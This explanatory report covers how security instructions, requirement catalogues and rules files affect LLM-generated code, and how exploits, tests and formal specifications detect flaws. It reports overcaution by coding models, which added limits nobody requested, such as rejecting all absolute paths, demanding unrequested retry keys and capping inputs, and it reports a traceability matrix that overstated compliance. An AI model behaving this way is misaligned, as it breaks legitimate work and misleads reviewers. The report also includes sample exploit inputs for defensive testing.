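One CWEval task asks for a function that stores values in the header of a web response. An attacker who can put a line break in a value can add header lines. Given a plain request, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote code that stored the value without checking it. When given CWE records from an ordinary search, its code blocked the attack but accepted only a single language code such as `en-US`, so it would reject `en-US, en; q=0.9`, a normal list of a visitor's preferred languages.

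In another task, GPT-OSS-20B had to write code that lists the contents of any valid directory. After researchers optimised the prompt for security, its code passed the security test in all five attempts but the functional test in only one. Some of its solutions refused every absolute path and others allowed only the current working directory, though nobody had asked for either restriction.

Security instructions can make models solve fewer programming problems, even when security matters little to the task. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) added a security instruction to general programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The share of problems solved fell by 6.2 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 and by 4.1 points for o4-mini.

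A team that adds a security instruction should therefore rerun its functional tests with many unusual but legitimate inputs. Testing with `en-US` alone would not have exposed the header problem.

### Vague and contradictory requests

How clearly a developer describes the feature may matter as much as any security wording. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, wrote four versions of 165 Python tasks, from an expert's precise description to a novice's confused one. None mentioned security. They gave the requests to ten models and measured how often working code was vulnerable:

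| Type of weakness | Clear | Mostly clear | Vague | Vague and contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 49.8% |
| Handling of errors and exceptions | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
| Protection mechanisms, such as encryption | 31.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% | 38.0% |
| Injection | 31.3% | 32.6% | 27.1% | 30.8% |

The invoice page helps explain the first row. A complete description specifies who downloads which invoices, which is most of an access rule even if the word "security" never appears. If the prompt is only "Make a page for invoices", the model has to invent the rule. Injection flaws, in which an attacker's text runs as a command, depend less on such facts and more on whether the model uses the safe way to build a database query.

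Asking the models to review their code as security experts had almost the opposite pattern. With clear requests, the review cut the injection rate from 31.3% to 14.6% but left the rate of access-control flaws about the same. With the worst requests, it cut access-control flaws from 49.8% to 42.4%, still three times the rate for clear requests without a review. A reminder can prompt a model to apply information it already has, but it can't supply a rule that only the requester knows.

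The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. An automated review decided which code was vulnerable. People and a model graded the prompts, and the paper labels its figures for agreement between them as placeholder values. The most confused requests also combine missing details with contradictions, so the last column can't show which had the larger effect.

In *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) separated three kinds of difficult request: those with vague requirements, those that omit where the software will run, and those that ask for something unsafe, such as turning off certificate checks. More than 56% of the code from each of eight models was vulnerable. Adding security guidance reduced the rate by 37% to 45%, depending on the model. However, the published example of an unguided prompt already asks for secure code, so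 the study may have compared more specific guidance with a general reminder rather than with no guidance.

The guidance helped least when the request itself conflicted with security. In those cases, the net gain was only 12 percentage points, and insecure code replaced secure code 19% of the time. Chance could explain these reversals, because the researchers generated each program separately, with settings that make answers vary. If 48% of programs were secure before the guidance and 40% were insecure after it, pairing them at random would produce a reversal 0.48 × 0.40 = 19% of the time. The small net gain is better evidence that a reminder can't resolve a conflict between what the requester wants and what is safe.

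### Why studies disagree about the general reminder

Some experiments suggest that a general reminder transforms a model's code, and others that it does almost nothing. In *Broken by Default*, for instance, explicit security instructions made little difference. The tests that compare it with a plain request show how wide the range is:

| Model and tasks | Plain request | General reminder | What counted as success |
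|---|---|---|---|
| Six commercial models, CyberNative | 21.8% | 84.3% | A judge model labels the code safe |
| Claude Opus 4.5, BaxBench | 56.1% | 66.1% | The program works and resists exploits |
| Gemma 4 31B, BaxBench (three languages) | 33.8% | 37.3% | The program works and resists exploits |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, CWEval (48 tasks) | 86.7% | 87.9% | The code passes functional and security tests |

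Differences between models are clearly part of the explanation. Xu and colleagues also gave the CyberNative tasks to four small open models with a general reminder, and the same judge labelled 33.9% of their code safe, compared with 84.3% for the commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 also gained more on BaxBench than Gemma did, which fits the original finding that reasoning models benefited most. A stronger model can presumably work out more of what "secure" should mean for a given task.

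The tasks also matter, because some CyberNative requests explicitly ask for something unsafe. One asks the model to copy a long string into a ten-character space with `strcpy`, a C function that doesn't check whether the text fits. A model that obeys will fail. The reminder gives it a reason to depart from the request, so a large jump is not surprising. A typical feature request contains no such instruction, so the jump probably wouldn't carry over.

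The choice of test oracle can hide a large effect or create one. On CyberNative, nobody checked whether the safe code worked. The judge was right 95.5% of the time on the collection's own examples, but only 83.8% on 142 generated programs that people had labelled.

The Claude Code result shows the reverse problem, where looking only at the joint score hides most of the security reminder's effect. Al Mamun and Uddin ran 240 sessions with each prompt. When asked only for working code, the agent produced 226 working programs, 18 of them insecure. When also asked for secure code, it produced 213 working programs, two of them insecure. There were 16 fewer insecure working programs with the reminder, but 13 fewer programs worked, so the number that were both correct and secure rose only from 208 to 211.

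A general reminder is therefore worth including with a strong model, as long as somebody checks the functions afterwards. A team can measure how much this helps on its own code by comparing the first two ticket versions in the test described earlier.

### Training a model to do without the reminder

If a reminder helps, a model's developer could train the model to behave as if it always received one, which is the idea behind SecPI. Wang, Mündler and colleagues used a model to select, from a collection of ordinary Python problems, 1,327 whose solutions might contain a vulnerability. They gave each problem to DeepSeek R1 with detailed instructions to list the relevant CWE types, draft a solution, and revise it to prevent those weaknesses. They then trained other models on the problems and DeepSeek's reasoning and code, without the instructions. The trained models learned to produce the security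 analysis in response to a plain request.

In one example, QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, was asked to write a function that returns "Welcome" and a username for display on a web page. It inserted the name unchanged, so someone could choose a username containing code that would run in a visitor's browser. When told to write secure code, it only stripped the spaces around the name. After SecPI training, it identified the attack and converted the dangerous characters without a reminder.

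QwQ's rate of producing code that was both correct and secure rose from 48.2% to 62.2% on CWEval, but only from about 18% to 22% on BaxBench, even though the researchers had first trained the model on BaxBench's format. The method cost under $100 for a 32-billion-parameter model, and scores on ordinary programming problems fell by at most 6.8 percentage points.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the detailed instructions. When Wang, Mündler and colleagues put them in the untrained model's prompt, its correct-and-secure rate on CWEval was only 1.5 points below the trained model's. A team that can't train a model could get a similar effect by asking an existing one to list specific weaknesses, write a draft and then revise it.

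The researchers also tried training on reasoning that DeepSeek had produced with the correct CWE types in its prompt. Naming the types in the untrained model's prompt gave the best results, but naming them in DeepSeek's prompt produced worse training material. DeepSeek took the listed weaknesses as given and did not search for others, so the trained model practised meeting requirements set by someone else and never learned to search for weaknesses itself.

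SecPI sets security requirements during training, before the requester types anything. The researchers chose the CWE catalogue as the framework, one model classified which problems involved security, and DeepSeek specified what a secure solution to each would prevent. The most common weaknesses in the training problems were runaway recursion and path traversal, both sensible to guard against in almost any program.

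For the invoice page, such a model might well restrict visitors to the folder without a reminder. But the plain request doesn't specify whether an accountant may download invoices for several clients, so the model would have to decide. The requester might not realise it had done so, because the request contains no security requirements to compare with the code. A developer can at least ask the model to list the requirements it assumed, and then correct the wrong ones.

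## Choosing the requirements that apply and giving them to the coding agent

Many applications need the same protections, so an organisation can keep a catalogue of security requirements instead of writing new ones for every feature. It can choose the ones that apply to each application and give them to the coding agent with the task. The agent then has fewer requirements to infer, and a reviewer can check the code against those it was given.

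### From a risk level to a line of code

Farinha tested a version of this procedure that uses the manual mentioned earlier, called SbD-ToE. For the invoice page, it would work like this:

1. **Classify the application.** The ratings for exposure, sensitive data and impact together give a level from L1 (lowest) to L3. The page faces the internet and holds confidential documents, so the team might propose L2.
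2. **Have an engineer approve the level.** The level decides which requirements apply, and a developer with a deadline has a reason to choose a low one.
3. **Select the matching requirements.** One public catalogue is OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), which also has three levels. Farinha's software matches words in the task to groups of requirements in the manual, then filters them by level.
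4. **Deliver them when the agent writes the code.** The agent requests the requirements through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use outside tools.
5. **Trace each requirement to the code.** Every requirement has a permanent identifier, which the agent can put in a comment beside the line that implements it.

The result might look like this, with invented identifiers:

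```python
def get_invoice(customer, name):
    path = (FOLDER / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(FOLDER):    # FILE-03: stay inside the folder
        raise NotFound()
    if owner_of(path) != customer.id:      # ACCESS-01: check permission
        raise NotFound()
    return path.read_bytes()
```

The catalogue can't settle whether accountants may download their clients' invoices. The agent assumed that they may not, and the comment at least shows the billing team where to look.

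### What the requirements changed on DualGauge

Farinha's first experiment used the benchmark from *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which has 307 tasks described only in words. Each task has functional tests and security tests. Each security test specifies an attack and an outcome the attack must not achieve, which together form a small threat model. A language model reads the code and a record of what the program did, then judges whether the attack succeeded.

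In every language, each of the ten main models that Patir and colleagues tested passed every test of both kinds on fewer than 15% of tasks. The programs often had some protection, but not enough. One joined the requested file name to the permitted folder with Python's `os.path.join`, which silently drops the folder if the name begins with a slash.

Farinha gave 59 of the Python tasks to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, once with the task alone and once with the requirements for an L2 application.

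| Result | Task alone | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all security tests | 26 of 59 (44.1%) | 46 of 59 (78.0%) |
| Passed all functional tests | 25 of 59 (42.4%) | 20 of 59 (33.9%) |
| Passed all tests of both kinds | 12 of 59 (20.3%) | 18 of 59 (30.5%) |
| Individual security tests passed | 77.4% | 93.0% |
| Individual functional tests passed | 69.7% | 68.5% |

The security gain is too large to attribute to chance, since 23 tasks went from failing to passing and only three went the other way. Programs passed 30 of the 34 path traversal tests with the requirements and 16 without them. But Farinha had chosen the joint result as the main measure in advance, and its rise from 12 to 18 tasks was not statistically significant.

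That rise also depends on a fix to DualGauge's test runner, which had put a line in the wrong place and stopped 22 of the programs written with requirements from starting. Before Farinha fixed this, only 11 of the programs written with requirements passed both kinds of test. The fix seems legitimate, because it was three lines long and didn't change the results for programs written from the task alone.

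The security scores also have problems. The judge passed every security test for two programs that hadn't run properly, and in two other verdicts it cited a requirement identifier from a comment as a reason to pass the code. Farinha also adjusted the agent's instructions during a day of trial runs that included 33 of the 59 tasks, so the setup may suit those 33 unusually well.

### More secure code, but less that works

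The second experiment used BaxBench, which attacks complete web backends with real exploits. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one program for each of the 28 scenarios, all in the FastAPI web framework. A separate agent had chosen the requirements and added them to the prompt without knowing what the exploits would test.

| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Secure share of correct code |
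|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 26 | 17 | 9 | 65% |
| Selected requirements | 21 | 18 | 3 | 86% |
| Named-weakness reminder | 27 | 23 | 4 | 85% |

The requirements matched the named-weakness reminder on the share of correct programs that were secure, which is impressive because a developer could actually use the requirements. But they produced only one more program that was both correct and secure than the plain request did. The share rose mostly because six fewer of the working programs were insecure, and the total number of working programs fell by five.

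In two further runs, Claude Code wrote the programs with Claude Opus 4.7. The share of correct programs that were secure rose again, but the number of programs that were both correct and secure fell from 16 to 15 in FastAPI and from 18 to 16 in Flask, another framework. With 28 scenarios, such small differences are weak evidence of a real change. Farinha estimates that a run of this size had only about a 14% chance of detecting a true improvement of 12.5 percentage points.

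Farinha didn't test a general security reminder on either benchmark, so we can't tell from the experiments how much of the gain came from the selected requirements and how much from mentioning security at all. This is the most important missing comparison, because a general reminder accounted for most of the improvement in BaxBench's published results for Claude Opus 4.5.

The experiments also can't show whether people classify applications well, because Farinha assigned L2 to every task. Each experiment used one model and one attempt per task. Farinha designed the manual, the selection software and the MCP server, and domain experts haven't reviewed the catalogue's content.

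### Was the code wrong, or the test?

One of the BaxBench programs that stopped working was a login service. Its specification says that a login request has two fields, `email` and `password`. The selected requirements came with an instruction to reject unknown fields, so the model wrote this (slightly shortened):

```python
class LoginRequest(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid")
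    email: EmailStr
    password: str
```

The functional test registered a user, then reused the registration data to log in:

```json
{"email": "user1@example.com", "password": "pass1", "name": "John Doe"}
```

The program rejected `name` and returned error 401, which normally means the login details are wrong. The functional test failed. One of the security tests logged in the same way, so it couldn't finish either. The program written from the plain request ignored the extra field, passed the functional test and resisted every exploit.

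The test author has the better case. The specification uses the OpenAPI format, which allows undeclared fields unless a specification forbids them. Rejecting them can be useful when a program copies everything it receives into an account, since an attacker might add `"is_admin": true`. But a login only has to read the email and password, so ignoring the name is just as safe. The 401 error also makes the problem hard to diagnose, because a customer with the right password would be told that the login had failed.

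In other cases, the code has the better argument:

| What the test used | What the program did | Who has the better case |
|---|---|---|
| A login with an undeclared `name` field | Rejected it | The test |
| The password `pass1` | Required at least 8 characters | The code, since NIST's guidelines set the same minimum |
| An 11-character secret key | Refused to start | The code, since 11 characters give at most 88 bits and the standard Farinha cites asks for 256 |
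| A request that didn't state its content type | Rejected it | It depends on what real clients send |

These conflicts account for four of the six scenarios that worked with the plain request but failed with the requirements. The other two failed because of ordinary mistakes, such as using a library that wasn't installed.

Farinha later replaced the passwords, keys and card numbers in the tests with values that met published standards, and ran the Claude Code programs again. In FastAPI, 20 programs written with the requirements were correct and secure, compared with 17 from the plain request. In Flask, the count was 19 for both. Farinha chose these changes after seeing the earlier results, so they are stronger evidence that the test values matter than that the requirements help.

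DualGauge had similar conflicts. Of the 23 tasks that newly passed all their security tests, 17 failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributed seven of those failures to a security requirement that the test didn't expect, four to details missing from the task, four to the test environment and two to mistakes by the model. Only one of the seven requirements was based on a published standard. The other six were sensible practices that somebody could reasonably decline.

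A strict requirement can therefore break a working client even when the agent implements it correctly. The requester should see the selected requirements before the agent writes the code, because she may know that an old mobile app sends an extra field with every login.

### The regular expression nobody mentioned

A catalogue can also leave something out. In one BaxBench scenario, the exploit sends a malicious regular expression, which is a pattern for searching text. For example, the pattern `^(a+)+$` matches one or more groups of the letter a. If a program applies it to 30 a's followed by a b, the match must fail, but many regular expression engines first try every way of dividing the a's into groups. There are 2²⁹ ways, about 537 million, and each additional a doubles the number, so one request can keep a server busy for minutes.

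Farinha's software returned 41 requirements for this scenario, and none concerned how much computation regular expressions require. The program written with those requirements failed the test, as did the one written from the plain request. The program written with the named-weakness reminder, which mentioned this danger, passed.

A threat model gives the team a second chance to catch a missing requirement, which matters because a developer who sees 41 requirements might well assume that they cover everything important. Someone who asks how a visitor could overload the search page may think of search patterns that take a long time to run. The team can then add a requirement such as "stop any search after one second", and the next project gets it too.

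A catalogue entry can also be too brief to specify what the code should do. One DualGauge task asked for a function that calculates the *n*th Fibonacci number. The agent received only the titles of the relevant requirements, including one about controlled failure, and chose on its own to reject any *n* above 100,000. When tested with *n* = 10¹⁵, its program rejected the input immediately, while the program written without requirements ran until the test runner stopped it after 60 seconds. The judge passed both. The agent's limit was sensible, but a mathematician who needed the 200,000th number would have had to find out why the function rejected the input.

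### Measuring conformance instead of counting exploits

Each BaxBench scenario has between one and four security tests, which did not check many of the protections that the requirements added. For example, 16 of the 28 programs written with requirements limited how often or how heavily someone could use the service, and none of the programs written from the plain request did. Farinha found these limits by searching the text of the code, a method that can show a protection is present but not that it works.

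Farinha proposes that benchmarks also measure conformance:

conformance = applicable requirements that the code satisfies ÷ all applicable requirements

Each satisfied requirement should be traced to the code that implements it. Suppose 20 requirements apply to the invoice page. The selection software gives the agent 16 of them, and the code satisfies 14 of those but none of the other four. Conformance is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. The four requirements the agent didn't receive are specification failures, while the two it received but didn't satisfy are probably capability failures.

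The BaxBench programs suggest that tracing requirements to code is practical. When the prompt included the requirements, 27 of 28 programs cited requirement identifiers, 468 times in total. Only four of those citations used an identifier that the model hadn't received. For 15 requirements that each called for one specific protection, 95% of the citations were in files that contained that protection.

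Nobody has yet measured whether the code in these experiments meets the requirements. A comment that names a requirement is only the agent's claim to have met it, so somebody still has to check the code. The score also depends on who lists the applicable requirements. If the list left out the requirement on regular expressions, the vulnerable search page would get full marks. Farinha's planned study takes its list from published standards. Outside tools will judge the code, along with experts who do not know how the agent received the requirements.

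### A constitution for one project

A small team can write its requirements in a single document. In *Constitutional Spec-Driven Development*, Marri (2026) calls such a document a constitution and wrote one for a banking application. It has 15 principles, each with an identifier, a CWE number, a level (MUST, SHOULD or MAY), a way to implement it and a reason. SEC-010, for example, requires the application to verify the user's permissions on every access to a resource. A matrix lists the file and lines that implement each principle.

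The constitution helped catch the flaw that threatens the invoice page. The AI assistant, Claude, had written a function that returned any account whose number a customer supplied. SEC-010 required the function to check who owned the account.

One developer built the application twice with Claude, once with the constitution and once without it. The version with the constitution had 3 known types of violation in its code, compared with 11 in the other, and the developer reached a secure build in four days instead of nine. The result is promising, but one developer and one project aren't enough to show how much the constitution contributed. A person who builds the same application twice also learns from the first attempt.

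The matrix lists all 15 principles as fully implemented, although the comparison found three violations. Marri's corrected money-transfer code shows how this can happen. It rejects negative amounts, as the principles on input require, but as printed it never checks that the sender owns the account. A reviewer who checked the code only against those principles would approve it.

The assistant complied with 78% of the principles when it received all 15 at once and 96% when it received only the three to five that were relevant. These figures also come from the one project, but they fit the BRACE experiments, in which safety peaked with a similar number of CWE entries. Farinha's server returned at least 45,000 characters per request, and Claude Code usually saved the response to a file and read only part of it. The selection step therefore has to leave out some requirements so that the agent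 reads the ones that apply.

### One preamble for every task

The simplest option is to put the same short list of requirements before every request. Dhuri (2026), in *Specification Before Generation*, tested a 267-word preamble on 50 Python tasks about payments, dates, repeated requests and access. The preamble's rules include storing passwords only as slow, salted hashes and keeping file paths inside their intended folder. Five models completed each task with and without the preamble, and automatic checkers counted nine kinds of defect.

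| Model | Defects without preamble | Defects with preamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 30 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 148 | 23 |

Dhuri wrote both the preamble and the checkers, so the checkers look for the same defects that the preamble forbids. This is a fair test of whether models follow stated requirements, but it provides little evidence about other flaws. Bandit, an independent security scanner, found 53 problems of medium or high severity without the preamble and 11 with it, which is better evidence of a wider effect.

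Much of the gain had little to do with attackers. Money calculations accounted for 58 of the 125 defects removed, mainly because the preamble told models not to use floating-point numbers, which store most decimal fractions inexactly. Authentication and access accounted for only 11, falling from 19 defects to 8. A requirement seems to help most when the request doesn't already imply it. Two tasks already stressed time zones, and no model made a date error on them with or without the preamble.

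The study didn't test whether the programs worked. A follow-up, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), turned the preamble into a rules file for four coding agents and tested whether their code worked. The agents worked on small projects, and the checkers found no real defects with or without the file, so it had nothing to improve. With the file, three agents' scores on hidden functional tests barely changed, but Codex CLI's fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

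The cause was a rule about retries. If a customer clicks "Pay" twice, the program should charge her once, so the file told agents to require a unique key with any request that a client might repeat, and gave payments as an example. Codex CLI also required the key for requests that the tasks hadn't mentioned, and the hidden tests never sent one. The file told agents to implement exactly what each task asked, but also to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex CLI chose the strictest reading, while the other agents kept to what the tasks asked.

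The login problem recurs here, because the requirement was sound for payments but too broad for everything else. The wording "Any request to `/payments` must carry a unique key" would have left much less to interpret.

### Why a style guide is not a requirement

Many projects already have a rules file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects with such files. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and files written by a model lowered it by 2%, but both differences could be due to chance. The model-written files also raised costs by 23%.

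The agents did respond to the files, using a particular installation tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable benefit in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had made design or logic mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

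Dhuri's explanation is that most rules files are style guides. A style guide describes how to write the code, while a requirement states what must be true of the result:

| Style guide | Security requirement |
|---|---|
| Put file operations in `storage.py` | No request may return a file from outside `/srv/files/` |
| Use short functions with descriptive names | A customer may download only that customer's own invoices |
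| Follow the conventions of nearby code | The log must record who downloaded each invoice |

An agent could follow everything on the left and still leak every invoice. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a rule such as "always use parameterised database queries" both describes how to write code and prevents an attack. Even a pure style rule can affect security. Sun and colleagues found that telling agents to follow existing conventions made nearby code influence them more, whether that code was secure or not.

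The explanation is plausible, but the studies don't establish it. Gloaguen and colleagues, like Khatri, measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether the code was secure, so a file of good security requirements might have scored no better. Gloaguen and colleagues do recommend limiting human-written files to what the agent can't find elsewhere, such as specific conventions and non-functional requirements, which include security.

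There is little direct evidence about how rules files affect security. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) tested files that discouraged defensive checks. Changes in the share of secure solutions ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern across at most 36 tasks.

Even a well-written requirement in such a file is only text that the model interprets. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, searched 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files for security rules and estimated that only about 4% to 16% of the rules found had a matching control built into Claude Code. A permission setting can enforce "Never run `npm publish`" by blocking that exact command, but "Never put customer secrets in logs" has no matching control because enforcing it requires recognising a secret first. A developer who writes both rules gets no sign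 of which one the tool can enforce.

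## Turning requirements into tests and formal properties

A security requirement constrains code only if something can detect when the code breaks it. A permission setting is enough to enforce a ban on a command, but for most other requirements somebody has to write a test, an exploit or a formal property. That person's choices then determine what counts as secure in practice.

Those choices can change a model's score. In *AutoBaxBuilder* (2026), von Arx, Mündler and colleagues had a language model write a second set of exploits for BaxBench's 28 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct-and-secure rate was 70% with the original exploits, written by human experts, and 54% with the new ones.

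### Five kinds of detector

To test the invoice page for path traversal, an exploit could put a random string in a file outside the permitted folder and try to download it. AutoBaxBuilder gives its model a helper function for this trick. The exploit might look like this:

```python
flag = secrets.token_hex(16)
Path("/srv/secret.txt").write_text(flag)

for name in ["../secret.txt", ".../...//secret.txt", "/srv/secret.txt"]:
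    assert flag not in download(name)
```

The first file name is the ordinary attack. The second gets past a filter that deletes every `../` in one pass, and the third works on code that drops the folder when a name starts with a slash. If the string comes back, the page has leaked a file, so nobody has to judge whether the code looks risky. A page with a different weakness would still pass these tests.

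| Detector | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | The mistake its author had in mind | Inputs nobody thought of | Minutes to write |
| Executed exploit | Flaws that an attacker can really use | Attacks nobody wrote | Hours of expert work for each application |
| Static analyser | Common coding mistakes across a whole codebase | Rules specific to the application | Time spent on false alarms |
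| Model judge | Unusual flaws, including some that no fixed rule describes | Hard to predict | A model call per verdict, plus human checks |
| Formal proof | Every violation of the stated property | Anything outside the property and its assumptions | Writing the property and the proof |

Von Arx and colleagues prefer exploits to static analysers because an exploit demonstrates actual damage and works on programs in any language. An analyser applies the same rules to every project, which takes little effort, but it raises false alarms and misses flaws. Wienczkowski (2026), in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, adds that most analysers have no threat model, so they give the same warning about code that handles only internal data as about code that anyone on the internet can reach.

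A model judge can use a threat model if somebody supplies one, but it's less dependable, as Farinha's experiment showed.

### Flaws that cause no crash

Wienczkowski surveyed 55 peer-reviewed studies of automated security testing. Of the twelve compared systems that adapt to feedback or combine several methods, only two had a test oracle made for security. The others relied on general signals, such as whether the program crashed or a test reached new code.

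The count is rough because one person classified the studies, and the survey's table records no feedback for Securify, one of the two exceptions. The survey also excludes preprints, where much of the newest work on language models appears first. But the reason for the gap doesn't depend on the exact number.

A program that writes past the end of an array often crashes, so a crash is a useful sign of a memory flaw. But suppose a customer changes the number in a web address and receives another customer's invoice. The program retrieves the file and reports success. A tool can't distinguish this download from a legitimate one without information about who owns the invoice. The same problem arises with many flaws in business rules, such as allowing a customer to claim the same refund twice.

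A test needs two customers to detect Anna's download. It logs in as Anna, requests Ben's invoice and checks that the request is refused. Then it logs in as Ben and checks that he gets the file, because a page that refused everyone would pass the first check. The test takes perhaps ten minutes to write, but whoever writes it has to know the access rule. If Anna is Ben's accountant, she may be allowed to see the invoice.

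A model can write this kind of test too, although Wienczkowski reports that model-written tests often check too little. For example, a test might check only that the download function returns without an error, so the leaking page would pass. Models also frequently propose trivial rules for property-based tests, which try a general rule on many inputs. One such rule is that a function returns a value of the right type.

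### Exploits written by a model

AutoBaxBuilder tries to avoid weak tests by running every exploit on both a secure and a vulnerable version of a program. Four models first write programs for a scenario. GPT-5 then writes functional tests, looks for possible vulnerabilities and writes an exploit for each one. To check an exploit, GPT-5 takes one of the programs and repairs or introduces the vulnerability, without seeing the exploit's code. AutoBaxBuilder keeps the exploit only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the secure one.

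For BaxBench's scenarios, this produced 71 exploits, and a manual audit found only one unsound. In 11 scenarios, the exploits tested for the same weakness as the human experts' exploits, but more thoroughly. In another six, they covered types of weakness the experts had missed.

One of the six was a service that searches files for a piece of text. The experts had tested whether a search could reach files outside the permitted folder. GPT-5's exploits also covered programs that pass the search text to `grep`, a command-line tool. One exploit hid a command in the text that created a new file on a vulnerable server.

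In 164 of the 2,227 programs that passed both sets of functional tests, the human-written exploits detected a flaw and GPT-5's did not. The most common such flaw was poorly protected passwords. BaxBench's test checks the database for passwords stored as plain text, which GPT-5 never proposed doing.

Von Arx and colleagues traced where each of the 164 misses occurred:

| What happened to the exploit | Share of the misses |
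|---|---|
| GPT-5 never considered the vulnerability | 9% |
| GPT-5 proposed an exploit, but AutoBaxBuilder discarded it | 74% |
| AutoBaxBuilder kept the exploit, but it didn't work on this program | 18% |

Most of the discarded exploits hadn't reliably distinguished secure programs from insecure ones. This may have happened with the passwords, because a login page behaves the same from outside whether the database stores passwords or hashes. If so, the check that removes bad exploits also removes some real requirements whose violations a visitor can't see.

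Overall, GPT-5's exploits marked more than twice as many programs insecure as the human-written ones did. The human tests also had mistakes, including a functional test that confused seconds with milliseconds. A team that has the resources to run both sets should do so.

Both sets were unreliable on attacks that exhaust a server's memory, so the researchers left those attacks out of the main results. This was partly a specification problem, because nobody had stated how much memory a busy server may use.

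A new scenario costs less than $4 and takes about two hours to generate. A person then checks it in 15 minutes, whereas building one by hand takes three hours. But the check is better at catching bad exploits than at noticing when exploits are missing. Four reviewers examined a sample and rated 97% of the exploits sound, agreeing with each other 87% of the time. They rated 71% as having high coverage, but agreed on only 23% of those judgements.

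### The same mistake in the code and the test

If one model writes both the code and the test, both may contain the same wrong assumption. For example, the model could write a page that lets any logged-in customer download any invoice, and a test that treats this as correct. The test would pass, and the team would have more confidence in the page.

A formal specification states in logic what a program must do, so that software can try to prove that the program does it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each program with its written requirement and asked for a formal specification, without saying that the program was wrong. If the specification matches the requirement, the proof should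 fail, because the program doesn't meet the requirement.

Each model produced a specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. Of the 1,730 specifications with valid syntax, 185 let an incorrect program pass. Of those, 111 contained the same mistake as the program, and the other 74 were too weak to reveal it.

The rate of 185 in 1,730 (11%) may understate how often valid specifications let a wrong program pass, because the proof software verified only 31% of the valid specifications that the models wrote for correct programs. For programs without branches or loops, which are easier to prove things about, 60 of 210 valid specifications (29%) let a wrong program pass.

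People made the mistakes in this study, so it doesn't quite show how well a model would test its own code. A model that misread a requirement when it wrote the code might do worse, because it could easily misread the requirement again. On the other hand, the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have caught some of the errors.

A successful proof can also come from a specification that merely repeats the code. One correct program counted the cells in a diamond-shaped pattern with the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 received only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. When it also received the requirement, it wrote a specification that was probably better, defining the pattern step by step as the requirement did, but the software couldn't complete the proof.

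Wang and colleagues had the models work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before seeing the code, then revise the specification using feedback. This raised the share of wrong programs with a correct specification from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 did best after one revision and then got worse, possibly because further revisions made the specification match the faulty code more closely.

Asking an agent to test its own work has had mixed results. Von Arx and colleagues told two coding agents to write correctness and security tests for their BaxBench programs, and compared them with the same models making a single attempt with a general security reminder. On the original exploits, GPT-5 produced correct and secure programs 59% of the time as an agent and 52% in a single attempt, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 54% of the time as an agent and 70% in a single attempt. The two setups differed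 in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tests, but it does show that self-written tests aren't a substitute for independent ones.

AutoBaxBuilder also checked whether models scored unusually well on scenarios they had helped create, and found no systematic advantage. But it tries its exploits on programs from several models, a comparison that an agent testing only its own program lacks.

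For the invoice page, the simplest precaution is to have someone write the two-customer test from the access rule before looking at the code. A different model could write the test, but if the request omits the rule, the test and the code may rely on the same guess.

### A formal property for the download page

Any list of file names leaves out some attack. A formal property can cover every possible name at once:

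∀ *n*, *f*: returns(*n*, *f*) ⇒ inside(*f*, `/srv/files/`)

In words, for every name *n* and file *f*, if the function returns *f* when asked for *n*, then *f* is inside the permitted folder. If a developer proves this, no arrangement of dots and slashes can make the function return a file outside that folder, including arrangements nobody has thought of.

Unfortunately, this function satisfies it too:

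```python
def get_file(name):
    raise NotFound()
```

A function that never returns any file satisfies a property that forbids returning files from outside a given folder. To rule out such a function, the developer needs a second property that requires it to return the files people are supposed to get.

The first property also doesn't mention customers, so a page that gives Anna Ben's invoice satisfies it. With *c* for the customer, the two properties could become:

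- returns(*c*, *n*, *f*) ⇒ inside(*f*, `/srv/files/`) and permitted(*c*, *f*)
- permitted(*c*, *f*) and *n* is the name of *f* ⇒ returns(*c*, *n*, *f*)

These are much better, but somebody still has to define "permitted". For example, somebody has to decide whether accountants may see their clients' invoices, because the logic works equally well either way.

Another gap is that the result of a check can become outdated before the program acts on it. The function `get_invoice` shown earlier works out the full path, checks the folder and the owner, and then reads the file. If someone who can change files on the server replaces the invoice with a link to the password file just after the checks, the program follows the link and returns the passwords, even though each check was correct when it ran.

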